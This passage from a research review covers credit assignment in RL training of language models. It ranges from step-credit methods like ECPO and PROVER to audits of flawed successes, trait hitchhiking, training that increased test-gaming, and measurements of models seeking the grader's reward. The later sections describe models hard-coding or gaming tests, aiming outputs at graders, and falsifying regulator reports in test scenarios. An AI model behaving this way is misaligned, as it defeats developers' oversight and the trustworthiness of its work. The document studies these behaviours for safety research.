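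GiGPO's comparisons can be based on very few visits. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a state that eight attempts pass through. Seven take action A, and six of those succeed. The other takes action B and succeeds. Ignoring the discount, the average return is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. GiGPO's step credit for B is therefore (1 − 0.875) / 0.33 = +0.38, while A's averages −0.05, so training shifts toward B because of a single attempt.

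During training on ALFWorld, the share of states with such uneven evidence grew from 9% to 28%. As a policy improves, it settles on one action at each state and takes the others only occasionally.

The correction that Li and colleagues propose, ECPO, has three stages:

1. **Shrink the estimates.** The program adds two imaginary visits with the average return to each action. A's estimated return becomes (6 + 2 × 0.875) / 9 = 0.861 and B's becomes (1 + 2 × 0.875) / 3 = 0.917.
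2. **Rescale them.** It subtracts 0.875 and divides by the spread between the actions, 0.031. This gives −0.45 for A and +1.34 for B.
3. **Weight them by reliability.** It multiplies by the share of the variation in returns that the choice of action explains, which is only 2% here. The final step credits are −0.01 for A and +0.03 for B.

The third stage has nearly all the effect in this example, because the second stage's rescaling almost cancels the first stage's shrinking. Without the shrinking, B would have had +1.40 after the second stage. The listed experiment settings also include a minimum reliability weight of 0.5 for states that pass certain checks, such as being at least seven steps into the attempt. With that minimum, B would get +0.67, which is more than GiGPO gives it.

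The problem is noise, not bias as Li and colleagues call it. Their calculation covers only the cases where B succeeds. If B had failed, GiGPO would have given it a credit of −1.73. So if B really succeeds half the time, its average credit in this example is −0.68, and training discourages it. The noise can still destabilize training.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, ECPO succeeded on 92.7% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 87.5% for GiGPO and 72.8% for GRPO. On WebShop, ECPO scored 71.9%, GiGPO 64.6% and GRPO 52.6%. With the 7-billion-parameter model, ECPO led GiGPO by only 1.1 points on ALFWorld and 2.3 on WebShop, less than the typical variation between GiGPO's runs. On ALFWorld with the smaller model, shrinking and reliability weighting each added about 2 points when used alone and 5.2 when used together.

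### Testing one pivotal segment

PROVER, a September 2026 method by Jung and colleagues, uses a language model to decide where to look and sampled continuations to decide how much credit to give. It applies to groups in which one, two or three of eight attempts succeed:

1. The program takes the shortest successful attempt. A judge compares it with the failures and proposes a segment of up to four turns that may have made the difference.
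2. The program restores the situation just before the segment and samples eight continuations, then does the same from just after it.
3. If the success rate is higher after the segment, the program adds the difference to GRPO's credit for the tokens in that segment. Otherwise it changes nothing.

Suppose two of eight shopping attempts succeed. GRPO without division by the standard deviation then gives each success +0.75. In the successful attempt with the detour, the judge picks the two turns in which the agent goes back and opens the right item. Two of eight continuations started before these turns succeed, compared with six of eight started after them. The success rate rises by 0.5, so the method raises the credit for the tokens in these turns to +1.25. The tokens for opening the wrong item keep their +0.75 because the method never reduces credit. Sound steps in the failed attempts also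 keep their penalty.

Jung and colleagues acknowledge that discarding negative differences also introduces a bias. If a segment has no effect and the agent succeeds half the time either way, the measured difference is still positive about 40% of the time by chance. The average bonus is then about +0.10, and more training doesn't remove this bias.

PROVER still did well. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's success rates in percent. One control, budget-matched GRPO, used the extra attempts for ordinary GRPO training, and another tested randomly chosen segments.

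| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 93.8 | 45.7 | 40.9 |
| Budget-matched GRPO | 93.3 | 44.9 | 41.2 |
| PROVER with random segments | 94.0 | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| PROVER | 98.3 | 47.9 | 47.0 |

The controls suggest that the choice of segment matters and that extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. On the search questions, 62.5% of the judge's segments raised the measured success rate, compared with 19.5% of random ones. Using the larger GPT-5.4 as the judge led to lower scores than using GPT-5.4-mini on all three tasks, and using a 9-billion-parameter open model led to the best ALFWorld score. Measuring at fixed points instead of chosen ones used 78% more generated tokens than GRPO on ALFWorld and averaged 60.6% over the three tasks, against 60.1% for GRPO and 64.4% for PROVER.

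Some of the differences are small. On ALFWorld's 134 test games, PROVER's lead over GRPO is about six games. The reported error margins come from repeated tests, so they don't show how much results might vary between training runs.

### Simulated tasks and uneven accounting

The main experiments used models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the agents that leading developers deploy. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (October 2026) still used ALFWorld and WebShop, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. These simulators suit the methods unusually well because a program can restore their states exactly and the limited choice of commands makes agents return to the same states. Without repeated states, GiGPO assigns the same credit as GRPO. *DiDPO* (2026) builds on GiGPO's comparison to train coding agents, where identical states are probably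 rarer.

Some comparisons also reuse earlier results. The ALFWorld scores that Li and colleagues list for GRPO and PPO match those of Feng and colleagues to the decimal, including the variation between runs, so they probably come from the same training runs. *T2SPO* also compares its results with reported GRPO scores. Small differences in software or settings could account for part of a gain measured this way. When Jung and colleagues trained GiGPO and GRPO with the same general settings, GiGPO averaged 1.5 points higher with the smaller model and 0.2 points lower with the larger one.

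The reported overhead often covers only the credit calculation. Li and colleagues put ECPO's overhead at 0.1%, because its formulas take 0.3 seconds longer than GiGPO's. But a complete training step took 283 seconds with GRPO, 303 with GiGPO and 339 with ECPO, mostly because generating the attempts took longer. They don't count this extra time as part of the method's overhead, but GRPO could make about 120 updates in the time ECPO needs for 100. PROVER generated only 17% more tokens than GRPO on the search questions, but each update took 62% longer.

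Jung and colleagues compared methods using the same number of attempts, a better control than most of these studies have, but they did not match training time or the judge's computation. In experiments on mathematics, matching training time reversed some of the gains from step credit. The large gains on ALFWorld with small models might remain if training time were equal, but leads of one or two points might not.

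## Audits of correct answers that rest on faulty steps

To audit a model's reasoning, researchers collect outputs that earned the reward, have people or another model check each step, and count the outputs that contain an error. A *flawed success* is an output with a correct final answer and at least one faulty step.

An audit of correct answers can identify faulty steps that training could have reinforced, but the net effect of training on those steps remains unclear because failed attempts may contain the same errors and get negative credit for them.

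### Human checks of school mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison of outcome and process supervision in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using a 70-billion-parameter model. For outcome supervision, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and then trained on those with the correct answer. For process supervision, it learned to imitate human-written solutions. Annotators then checked the steps behind 200 correct answers from each trained model for major mistakes.

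| Training | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a faulty step | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 23.5% | 19.8% | 7.9–31.7% |
| Human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% |
| Human solutions, then outcomes | 20.2% | 12.1% | 4.6–19.6% |

The low end of each range counts an error only if both raters marked one, and the high end counts it if either did.

Outcome and process supervision gave similar accuracy but different rates of faulty reasoning, although the ranges overlap. Outcome training may not have caused the extra errors, since only one of the two models had seen human solutions. The last row is a better test because it adds outcome training to the model that had imitated human solutions. Its rate of faulty reasoning rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, which was not statistically significant.

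Outcome labels even reduced faulty reasoning when used to train a reward model. Uesato and colleagues trained one to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be correct. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time but matched the outcome labels only 77% of the time, probably because recognizing a sound step is easier than working out the answer. Using this model to choose which solutions to train on cut the share of correct answers that rested on faulty steps from 12.4% to 5.5%. The researchers caution that mathematics is a favorable case because errors there usually spoil the answer. In other tasks, bad behavior can improve the outcome, as when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction.

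### Flawed successes in preference pairs

In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) audited both the training data and the trained model. Their model answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The training program explores a tree of possible steps, picks pairs of alternatives, and trains the model to prefer the better one in each pair. One version of the program ranked steps only by how well the resulting answers matched the correct one, while the other also used scores from a model that judges individual steps.

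With outcomes alone, 19.8% of the preferred trajectories in the pairs were flawed successes, which reach a correct answer through faulty steps. With step scores, the share was 10.7%. These figures count whole trajectories, so the faulty step may not be the one that the pair compares.

The difference persisted after training. On 1,500 questions, the outcome-only version gave 447 correct answers, 40.3% of which had a flawed intermediate step. The version with step scores gave 474, and 26.8% of those had a flawed step. That leaves about 267 correct answers without a flawed step for the outcome-only version and 347 for the version with step scores. Both versions used the same trees and training settings, so the choice of pairs probably caused the difference. But without a figure for the untrained model, the experiment can't show whether outcome-only training made the reasoning worse.

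The term "flawed" is also broad here, because the judge's instructions make "bad" the default label, and a step that only restates the question counts as bad.

### Why common flaws may still be discouraged

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that outcome rewards favor sound reasoning without checking it. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the success rate of those attempts, and β the success rate of the others. With large groups, the average credits under GRPO are

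- sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ
- faulty reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Sound reasoning gets positive credit on average as long as α is greater than β, an assumption that the researchers call logical coherence.

Suppose 30% of attempts are sound (p = 0.3), and that sound attempts succeed 90% of the time (α = 0.9) and faulty ones 20% of the time (β = 0.2). The overall success rate is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, and the standard deviation σ is 0.49. Sound attempts get an average credit of +1.00 and faulty ones −0.43. The one in five faulty attempts that succeed get +1.20 each, and the rest get −0.83. Training therefore discourages faulty reasoning overall, but an audit would still show that 0.14 / 0.41, or 34%, of the correct answers were flawed.

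The average can hide exceptions. A shortcut that works 60% of the time beats the 41% average, so training reinforces it until the policy's success rate passes 60%. If recalling a memorized answer always works, its credit never turns negative. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce faulty reasoning that happens to give the right answer. They also conclude that the share of sound reasoning rises steadily, but their proof doesn't guarantee this, because one common shortcut with positive credit can grow faster than many rare sound solutions.

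### Whether reasoning improves during training

To test their argument, Wen and colleagues modified Pass@K, a standard measure of the chance that at least one of K attempts has the correct answer. Their version, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if a judge also accepts its reasoning. Qwen2.5-32B caught up with an outcome-trained version of itself on Pass@K when K was large, but the trained version stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and 2025 at every K up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on two easier sets, and it had none on a set with many physics problems.

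In one training run, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose steadily on the training problems. But many correct answers still relied on flawed reasoning, even on easy problems where nearly all the answers had become correct.

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that, before training, 20% to 40% of correct answers from three models on math problems rested on flawed reasoning. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on outcomes, its accuracy rose, but the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed near 30%.

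These results conflict less than they seem to. If accuracy doubles from 20% to 40% and 30% of correct answers still have flawed reasoning, correct answers with sound reasoning double from 14% to 28% of attempts. CoT-Pass@K would improve even though a correct answer was no more likely to have sound reasoning behind it. The two studies still differ on the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning, possibly because they used different models and judges.

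A constant share is also unexpected in the simple example above, where raising p from 0.3 to 0.6 with α and β fixed would cut the flawed share from 34% to 13%. In the real run, the share may have held steady because faulty attempts also became more likely to succeed, or because the model started solving harder problems. Ding and colleagues found more flawed successes on problems that a model rarely solves.

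Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, report a less favorable result for questions about images. During outcome-only training of a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 51% to 54%. But the share of answers that were both correct and consistent with the written reasoning peaked at 51.2% early in training, then fell to 47.4%, almost the same as the untrained model's 47.3%. Flawed successes rose from about 3% of correct answers in the untrained model to 12%.

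The judge in this study only checked whether the conclusion of the reasoning matched the final answer. It would catch a solution that derives −11 and then answers 10, but it could miss faulty reasoning that leads to the stated answer.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, offer a possible explanation for such mismatches. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured two properties of its reasoning:

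- **Causal importance:** how much the probability of the model's answer changes when the reasoning is cut short.
- **Sufficiency:** whether another model gives the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and the question together.

Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both ended low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well or better.

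If the written reasoning doesn't affect the answer, the reward doesn't push the reasoning in any direction on average, so it can drift or get worse without lowering accuracy. Something similar may have happened with the image questions.

| Study | Task | What the judge checked | Change during outcome training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Mathematics | Whether the reasoning was valid and complete | Sound share of correct answers rose |
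| Ding and colleagues | Mathematics | Whether any step was unreliable | Flawed share stayed near 30% |
| Jia and colleagues | Questions about images | Whether reasoning and answer agreed | Mismatches rose from 3% to 12% of correct answers |
| Yu and colleagues | Puzzles | Whether the reasoning was enough to give the answer | Worse on 17 of 40 tasks |

### Guesses and remembered answers

The ease of guessing may also explain part of the difference. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, while some image questions list the possible answers. Easier guessing raises β and weakens the preference for sound reasoning.

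A model may also recall an answer that would be hard to guess. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four annotators examine correct answers with faulty reasoning from an outcome-trained 4-billion-parameter model. The most common fault, with 34 of 131 labels, was using an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by x without ruling out zero. Another 21 labels marked "miracle steps", where the correct result appeared without a valid derivation.

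The researchers then made the model answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other faults. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model sometimes remembered the answer.

Larger models made such errors too. Mang and colleagues chose 32 problems on which every correct answer from the small model had rested on faulty steps. On these problems, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25 also rested on faulty steps. The rates would probably be lower on ordinary problems. Both models date from 2025.

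### Errors by the judges

Most of these audits use a language model as the judge, and its mistakes can greatly distort the results. Suppose 10% of correct answers rest on faulty steps, and a judge catches 90% of those but also flags 15% of the sound ones. It would flag 9% + 13.5% = 22.5% of correct answers, more than twice the true rate. Ding and colleagues found that several models flagged too much, including trivial faults such as unsimplified fractions.

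A judge has more chances to wrongly flag a step in a longer solution. If it wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, and these errors are independent, it will flag 18% of flawless ten-step solutions and 45% of flawless thirty-step ones. A change in solution length during training could therefore look like a change in quality.

Running a judge repeatedly on the same solution helps only with the judge's random mistakes. Wen and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter judge three times on each solution and reported results for several voting rules. If the judge always overlooks a certain kind of error, all three runs will miss it, whichever voting rule is used.

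Agreement also varies by type of step. Kim and colleagues compared their judge with Claude Opus 4.7 on 499 steps, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for final answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps. Their count of flawed successes leaves out the final-answer step, where agreement was highest. The same judge and instructions produced the labels used to train the step scorer, so some of the measured improvement may come from learning that judge's preferences.

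Human labels are a useful check on model judges. In Mang and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 score of 0.90 against expert labels. F1 penalizes both missed errors and false alarms.

*Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) audits correct answers without a judge by keeping the first 90% of the reasoning, having the model finish it again, and checking the new answer. Short correct solutions often proved unreliable under this test. The test can expose a lucky guess, but it would pass a faulty argument that reliably leads to the right answer, because it measures the chance of reaching that answer rather than the validity of the steps.

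### Errors that the model corrects

Many audits count a solution as flawed if it contains any error, even one that the model later corrects. Suppose half of all attempts start with the wrong method, and 60% of those recover and succeed. The other half start correctly and succeed 90% of the time. Then 40% of the correct answers (0.30 / 0.75) contain an error, although all of them may end with a sound argument. Training on outcomes would still discourage the wrong start on average and reinforce noticing the mistake.

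Corrected errors can be a normal part of searching for information. Kim and colleagues examined Search-R1, an agent trained on outcomes, on questions that require combining facts from several articles. The agent answered 47.4% of questions correctly when its first search missed the needed passage but a later one found it, compared with 42.5% when the first search succeeded. The two groups contain different questions, so this doesn't show that failed searches help, but recovering from one was clearly not rare.

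Other errors don't affect the answer. When Mang and colleagues rewarded detailed, rigorous reasoning, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, while errors irrelevant to the answer rose from 67 to 118. The researchers attribute the increase to longer derivations, which create more chances for small slips. A simple count of errors would not distinguish between the two kinds.

Correct answers reached through faulty steps may still be useful early in training. Ding and colleagues tried giving them the same negative reward as wrong answers. Compared with using outcome rewards alone, accuracy on AIME 2024 improved more slowly at first but ended higher. They suggest that rewarding such solutions helps a weak model start finding correct answers, but holds it back once it can produce sound solutions.

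## Experiments on unrewarded traits that spread with success

Other experiments track an unrewarded trait, such as agreeing with the user, during a training run. Better credit assignment can stop such a trait from spreading only if misassigned credit causes it to spread.

### The Price equation for a training update

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applies the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, to training. Let s be an output's trait score, for example 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 otherwise. The trait level T is the average of s weighted by each output's probability P. An update changes that probability to P′, and the ratio ω = P′/P measures how strongly the update reinforced the output. The new probabilities sum to 1, so the average of ω under the old policy is also 1.

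If the update also changes an output's trait score, from s to s + Δs, the new trait level is

T′ = Σ P′ · (s + Δs) = Σ P · ω · (s + Δs) = E[ω · s] + E[ω · Δs],

where E is the average under the old policy. The old level is E[s]. Because ω averages 1, E[ω · s] − E[s] is the covariance of ω and s, so

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs].

The first term, selection, is positive when the update favors outputs that have the trait. The second, transmission, covers changes in the trait scores themselves. It is zero for any trait that can be read from the text, such as agreement with the user, because a given answer gets the same score whichever version of the model wrote it.

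Suppose a model has four possible outputs, and an update multiplies the probability of each correct output by 1.2 and each wrong output by 0.8.

| Output | Correct | Has the trait | Probability before | ω | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 0.40 | 1.2 | 0.48 |
| B | Yes | No | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| C | No | Yes | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| D | No | No | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 |

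The trait level rises from 0.60 to 0.64. The average of ω · s is 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the covariance is 0.64 − 0.60 = 0.04, which matches the increase. The update treats A the same as B and C the same as D, so the trait itself makes no difference. It spreads because 80% of the correct outputs have it, compared with 40% of the wrong ones. Soubki and colleagues call this *trait hitchhiking*.

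The equation holds for every possible update, including bad ones, so a good match with data doesn't confirm any theory of how training works. The ratio ω includes everything the update did, even side effects on outputs that the program never sampled. Computing ω requires the updated model, which is why Soubki and colleagues present the equation as a way to account for changes rather than forecast them. The covariance is also the same whether a trait causes success or only accompanies it.

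The first simulation used 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. A hidden quality determined each answer's chance of a reward, and the trait was correlated with that quality but had no effect on the reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, although the rewards were the same in both cases.

Each answer in this simulation was a single action, so there were no steps to divide the credit among. A method that used each answer's true advantage would also have spread the trait.

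### Hints that are right more often than a guess

Soubki and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a half-billion-parameter model, on arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6 with four answer options. Except in a control condition, each prompt included a hint, such as a user's remark, "My guess is B." The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. The reward was 1 for the correct option and 0 for anything else, whether or not the answer agreed with the hint. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates, and each update used eight responses to each of 16 new questions.

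The researchers measured the influence of hints on 512 other questions, giving each question two different wrong hints. They counted how often the model chose a wrong option when the hint suggested it, and subtracted how often it chose the same option when the hint suggested the other wrong one. If the model picks B 70% of the time when the hint is B and 10% of the time when the hint is C, the influence is 0.6. The influence is 0 for a model that ignores hints and 1 for a model that always copies them.

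The table compares the results with the success rates of two simple strategies during training.

| Hints that were right | Success from copying the hint | Success from picking one of the other options at random | Influence of wrong hints after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 30% | Near 0 |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | Near 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 17% | Near 1 |
| 75% | 75% | 8% | Near 1 |
| 90% | 90% | 3% | Near 1 |

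Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. The estimates from the Price equation came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition. Because the equation always holds, this agreement mainly shows that the researchers took enough samples to estimate the covariance well.

Copying spread where it beat guessing by a wide margin. With four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so when half the hints are right, copying doubles the success rate of a model that can only guess. Hints that are right 25% of the time carry no information, and in that condition copying didn't spread, as one would expect if accidental credit averages out.

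Credit assignment therefore doesn't seem to be the cause. A response could have at most 16 tokens, and the prompt asked for a single letter between two tags, so the model had almost no room to work out the answer in writing. Only the letter affected the reward, so equal credit and perfect credit would both reinforce the same letter. If the policy was right 30% of the time, copying a hint that was right half the time had an advantage of +0.2. For a model that could solve 90% of the questions, copying would have had an advantage of −0.4, and training would have discouraged it.

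By this reading, the model learned a shortcut: copying the hints earned rewards on the training prompts but failed on test prompts where every hint was wrong. Soubki and colleagues still count this as hitchhiking, because they define a hitchhiker as any trait that spreads without being an explicit target of the reward. That definition covers both the simulated trait, which did nothing, and hint-following, which was the best strategy available to a weak model. Repeating the experiment and letting the model write out its calculations would help to tell the two cases apart. If copying still spread in a model whose own calculations were right more often than the hints, the shortcut explanation would be wrong.

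The 10% condition fits the shortcut explanation less well. A guessing model would have done best by avoiding the hinted option, which would have made the influence −1/3. The influence stayed near zero, perhaps because avoiding the hint raises the success rate by only 5 percentage points over guessing, too little for the model to learn this strategy in 100 updates.

Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty λ · s from the reward, where s measures the unwanted trait. The penalty would have to be large here. With hints that are right 75% of the time, a model that copies the hint gets an average reward of 0.75 − λ, and one that guesses gets 0.25 − 0.25λ, because a quarter of its guesses agree with the hint by chance. Copying has the higher average reward until λ reaches two-thirds, and at that point a correct answer that happens to agree with the hint also loses two-thirds of its reward.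 Changing the prompts so that hints are right only 25% of the time would remove the incentive to copy without penalizing any correct answer.

### Traits inside the model

The transmission term matters for traits that researchers measure inside the model. Soubki and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each responding to particular kinds of text. In a 2-billion-parameter model, they chose the five features most positively correlated with correct answers before training, the five most negatively correlated, and five with almost no correlation. They then trained the model on school mathematics with GRPO for 20 updates.

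The positively correlated features generally became stronger and the negatively correlated ones weaker, mostly within the first five updates. The other five features stayed near their starting levels overall. This result is more informative than the match with the Price equation, because correlations measured before training could have failed to predict the direction of change.

The features may still have been related to success. Accuracy on the training problems rose from 16% to 63% in those 20 updates, which is fast for learning mathematics. The answer checker read the last line beginning "Answer:", and an untrained model that has just seen four worked examples may go on to invent a fifth question. If it answered that question in the same format, the checker would read the wrong answer. Some of the features may have marked responses that stopped before this happened.

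In that experiment, the researchers trained only the layers above the one they measured, so a given text always produced the same feature scores. When they trained all the layers, transmission became important for the positively correlated features, where its average size was 55% of the average measured change, compared with 2% for the negatively correlated features.

In one run, selection and transmission had opposite effects on a feature's level over the first three updates. Selection raised it by 0.097 because training favored outputs in which the feature was strong. Transmission lowered it by 0.143 because the updated model represented the same outputs with less of that feature, so the level fell by 0.046 overall. A developer who monitored only this level might conclude that the behavior the feature marks was becoming rarer, when outputs with that behavior were becoming more common.

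### Honest outputs that taught test-gaming

In 2025, researchers made a model more likely to game tests by training it only on solutions that didn't game them. The tasks were programming problems in which some of the test cases were wrong. An honest solution does what the problem asks, while a gamed one includes special code to pass the faulty test.

The researchers

1. gave GPT-4o-mini a system prompt that encouraged gaming the tests, and sampled ten solutions per problem;
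2. kept only honest solutions, along with the reasoning that came before them;
3. fine-tuned the model to imitate these outputs, without the system prompt.

The final set had 146 examples. A language model did most of the filtering, and one researcher then read many of the examples and removed two or three gamed solutions it had missed. The researchers had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed to tell which was honest.

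After this training, the model gamed tests more often, even though every final solution in the data was honest. The likely cause is the reasoning in the examples, which imitation reinforces along with the solutions. Half of the examples mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong.

The researchers also trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's outputs. Gaming became more common in GPT-4o but rarer in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often gamed the tests before this training. In all of them, gaming was more common than after ordinary training, which kept the system prompt in place.

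Several objections came up in the discussion that followed:

- **The comparison changes two things.** Ordinary training on honest solutions shows the model a prompt that encourages gaming, followed by an honest answer, so it may teach the model to ignore such prompts. Some of the difference may come from that lesson and not from the reasoning. The same problem affects the striking comparison in which honest data without the prompt led to nearly as much gaming as fully gamed data with it.
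- **The filter may select for talk about gaming.** Where gaming is easy, a model inclined to game will usually do so, and the filter removes the result. The solutions that remain may come disproportionately from cases where the model considered gaming and then didn't do it.
- **The reasoning was not isolated.** Training on the solutions alone, or on solutions with rewritten reasoning, would show how much of the effect depends on the reasoning.

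Another proposed explanation was *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though they don't visibly express it. This usually works only between models with the same starting point, so the effect on models with different starting points suggests that the visible content mattered too. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits can pass to a model in a similar way through a judge's rewards, even when the judge is scoring number sequences. Dividing those rewards more accurately among the steps wouldn't remove a trait they carry.

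The experiment used supervised training, so it provides limited evidence about reinforcement learning. The proof that equal credit is right on average requires samples from the current policy, but these samples came from the model under a different prompt. Suppose the model states an intention to pass the tests in 10% of its solutions without the prompt, and in 30% of the honest ones it writes with the prompt. Imitating those honest solutions moves the rate from 10% toward 30%, whether or not stating the intention helps.

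Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, with a reward for honest solutions, would probably have the opposite effect. Suppose that, without the prompt, the model states the intention in 10% of attempts, and that it games the tests 40% of the time after stating it and 10% of the time otherwise. Its chance of an honest solution is then 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.87 overall and 0.6 after stating the intention. The advantage of stating it is 0.6 − 0.87 = −0.27, so equal credit would discourage the statement on average.

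Finer credit could help in this case, even on the filtered data. Continuations sampled without the system prompt would show that the statement lowers the chance of an honest solution. The training program could then give the statement negative credit in an output that ended honestly. Imitation, by contrast, gives the statement and the honest solution the same positive weight.

### Measuring whether a model aims at its grader

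The most worrying trait in this group is *reward-seeking*, which means working out what the grader rewards and acting on it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking, or earning a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. A model is seeking reward without hacking if, for example, it considers hard-coding the answers to some tests but decides against it because a grader would probably notice. Its output is what the developers wanted, so neither an outcome reward nor an audit of the finished program would reveal the motive.

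*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a test for this that changes what a model believes about its grader and checks whether its behavior changes to match. The researchers fine-tune two copies of the model on invented articles, papers and textbook pages. In the first copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in Python), while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary for-loops. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. The *grader gap* is the rate of list comprehensions in the first copy minus the rate in the second. If the rates are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. A negative gap means that the model tends to follow the other authority's preference.

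The opposing authority is important to the design. Without it, the documents would describe only the grader's taste, and a model might write more list comprehensions because it had read so much about them or assumed that users liked them too.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to several checkpoints from one capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3, which included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap stayed small and changed less.

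The same method affected honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it couldn't finish its task without that tool. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. One copy of the model had learned that graders reward finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The two copies behaved similarly when they came from an early checkpoint but very differently when they came from a late one.

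The researchers checked the measure on models whose tendencies they already knew. Training to exploit graders had raised the average grader gap for list comprehensions from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They also trained one model to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each sided most with the authority it had been trained to please.

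These checks are better evidence for the measure than for the claim that outcome rewards caused the trend in o3. All the o3 checkpoints came from a single run, and there was no comparison run with a different reward. Late checkpoints may also be better at acting on what they read in training documents. If so, the gap would grow even if the model's preference for the grader stayed constant, while the gaps between other authorities would stay near zero because there is no strong preference between them to amplify.

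If reward-seeking spreads because it earns more reward, finer credit assignment would not prevent it. Reasoning about the grader would then have a positive advantage, and a less noisy method might reinforce it sooner than giving every step equal credit would.

### Why varied training may favor general strategies

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for identifying which pressures in training make a trait more common. It is meant to explain the sources of the total selection effect given by Soubki and colleagues' equation. The researchers tested the framework on several models and kinds of reinforcement learning. One of its predictions is that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies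 that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose each environment has its own habit that always succeeds, and the model shows it in 1% of its attempts there. Reasoning about the grader also always succeeds, and the model does it in every environment, but in only 0.01% of attempts. Training consists of a million attempts, divided equally among the environments. At these starting rates, training can reinforce the following numbers of successes.

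| Environments | Successes from each local habit | Successes from reasoning about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 |

With more environments, each local habit gets less practice, while reasoning about the grader gets as much as before. This general strategy catches up with the local habits when the number of environments equals the ratio of the starting rates, which is 100 here. If it started out ten times rarer, it would need ten times as many environments. *Physics of RL*, which studies a toy model of the same question, also finds that enough variety can make up for a low starting probability, and that the boundary is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes.

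The calculation assumes that reinforcing the strategy in one environment strengthens it fully in all the others. A comment on *Physics of RL* points out the same assumption in that work's model, and adds that a motive might also win because it improves faster with practice. Reasoning about rewards could lead an AI to try effective strategies sooner, even if such reasoning worked poorly at first.

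Reward-seeking doesn't appear in every model trained on outcomes. In December 2026, a participant in a training course on AI safety repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The growth in reward-seeking did not recur, as vigji (2026) reports in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*

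The o3 and Olmo results can both be right, since the two models differ in far more than their rewards. Less varied training could explain why Olmo showed no effect, but so could shorter training or less thorough learning of the invented documents. Neither study varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed. A direct test of variety would train copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of task, with the same amount of compute, and compare their grader gaps.

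## Experiments that keep the final reward from reaching some steps

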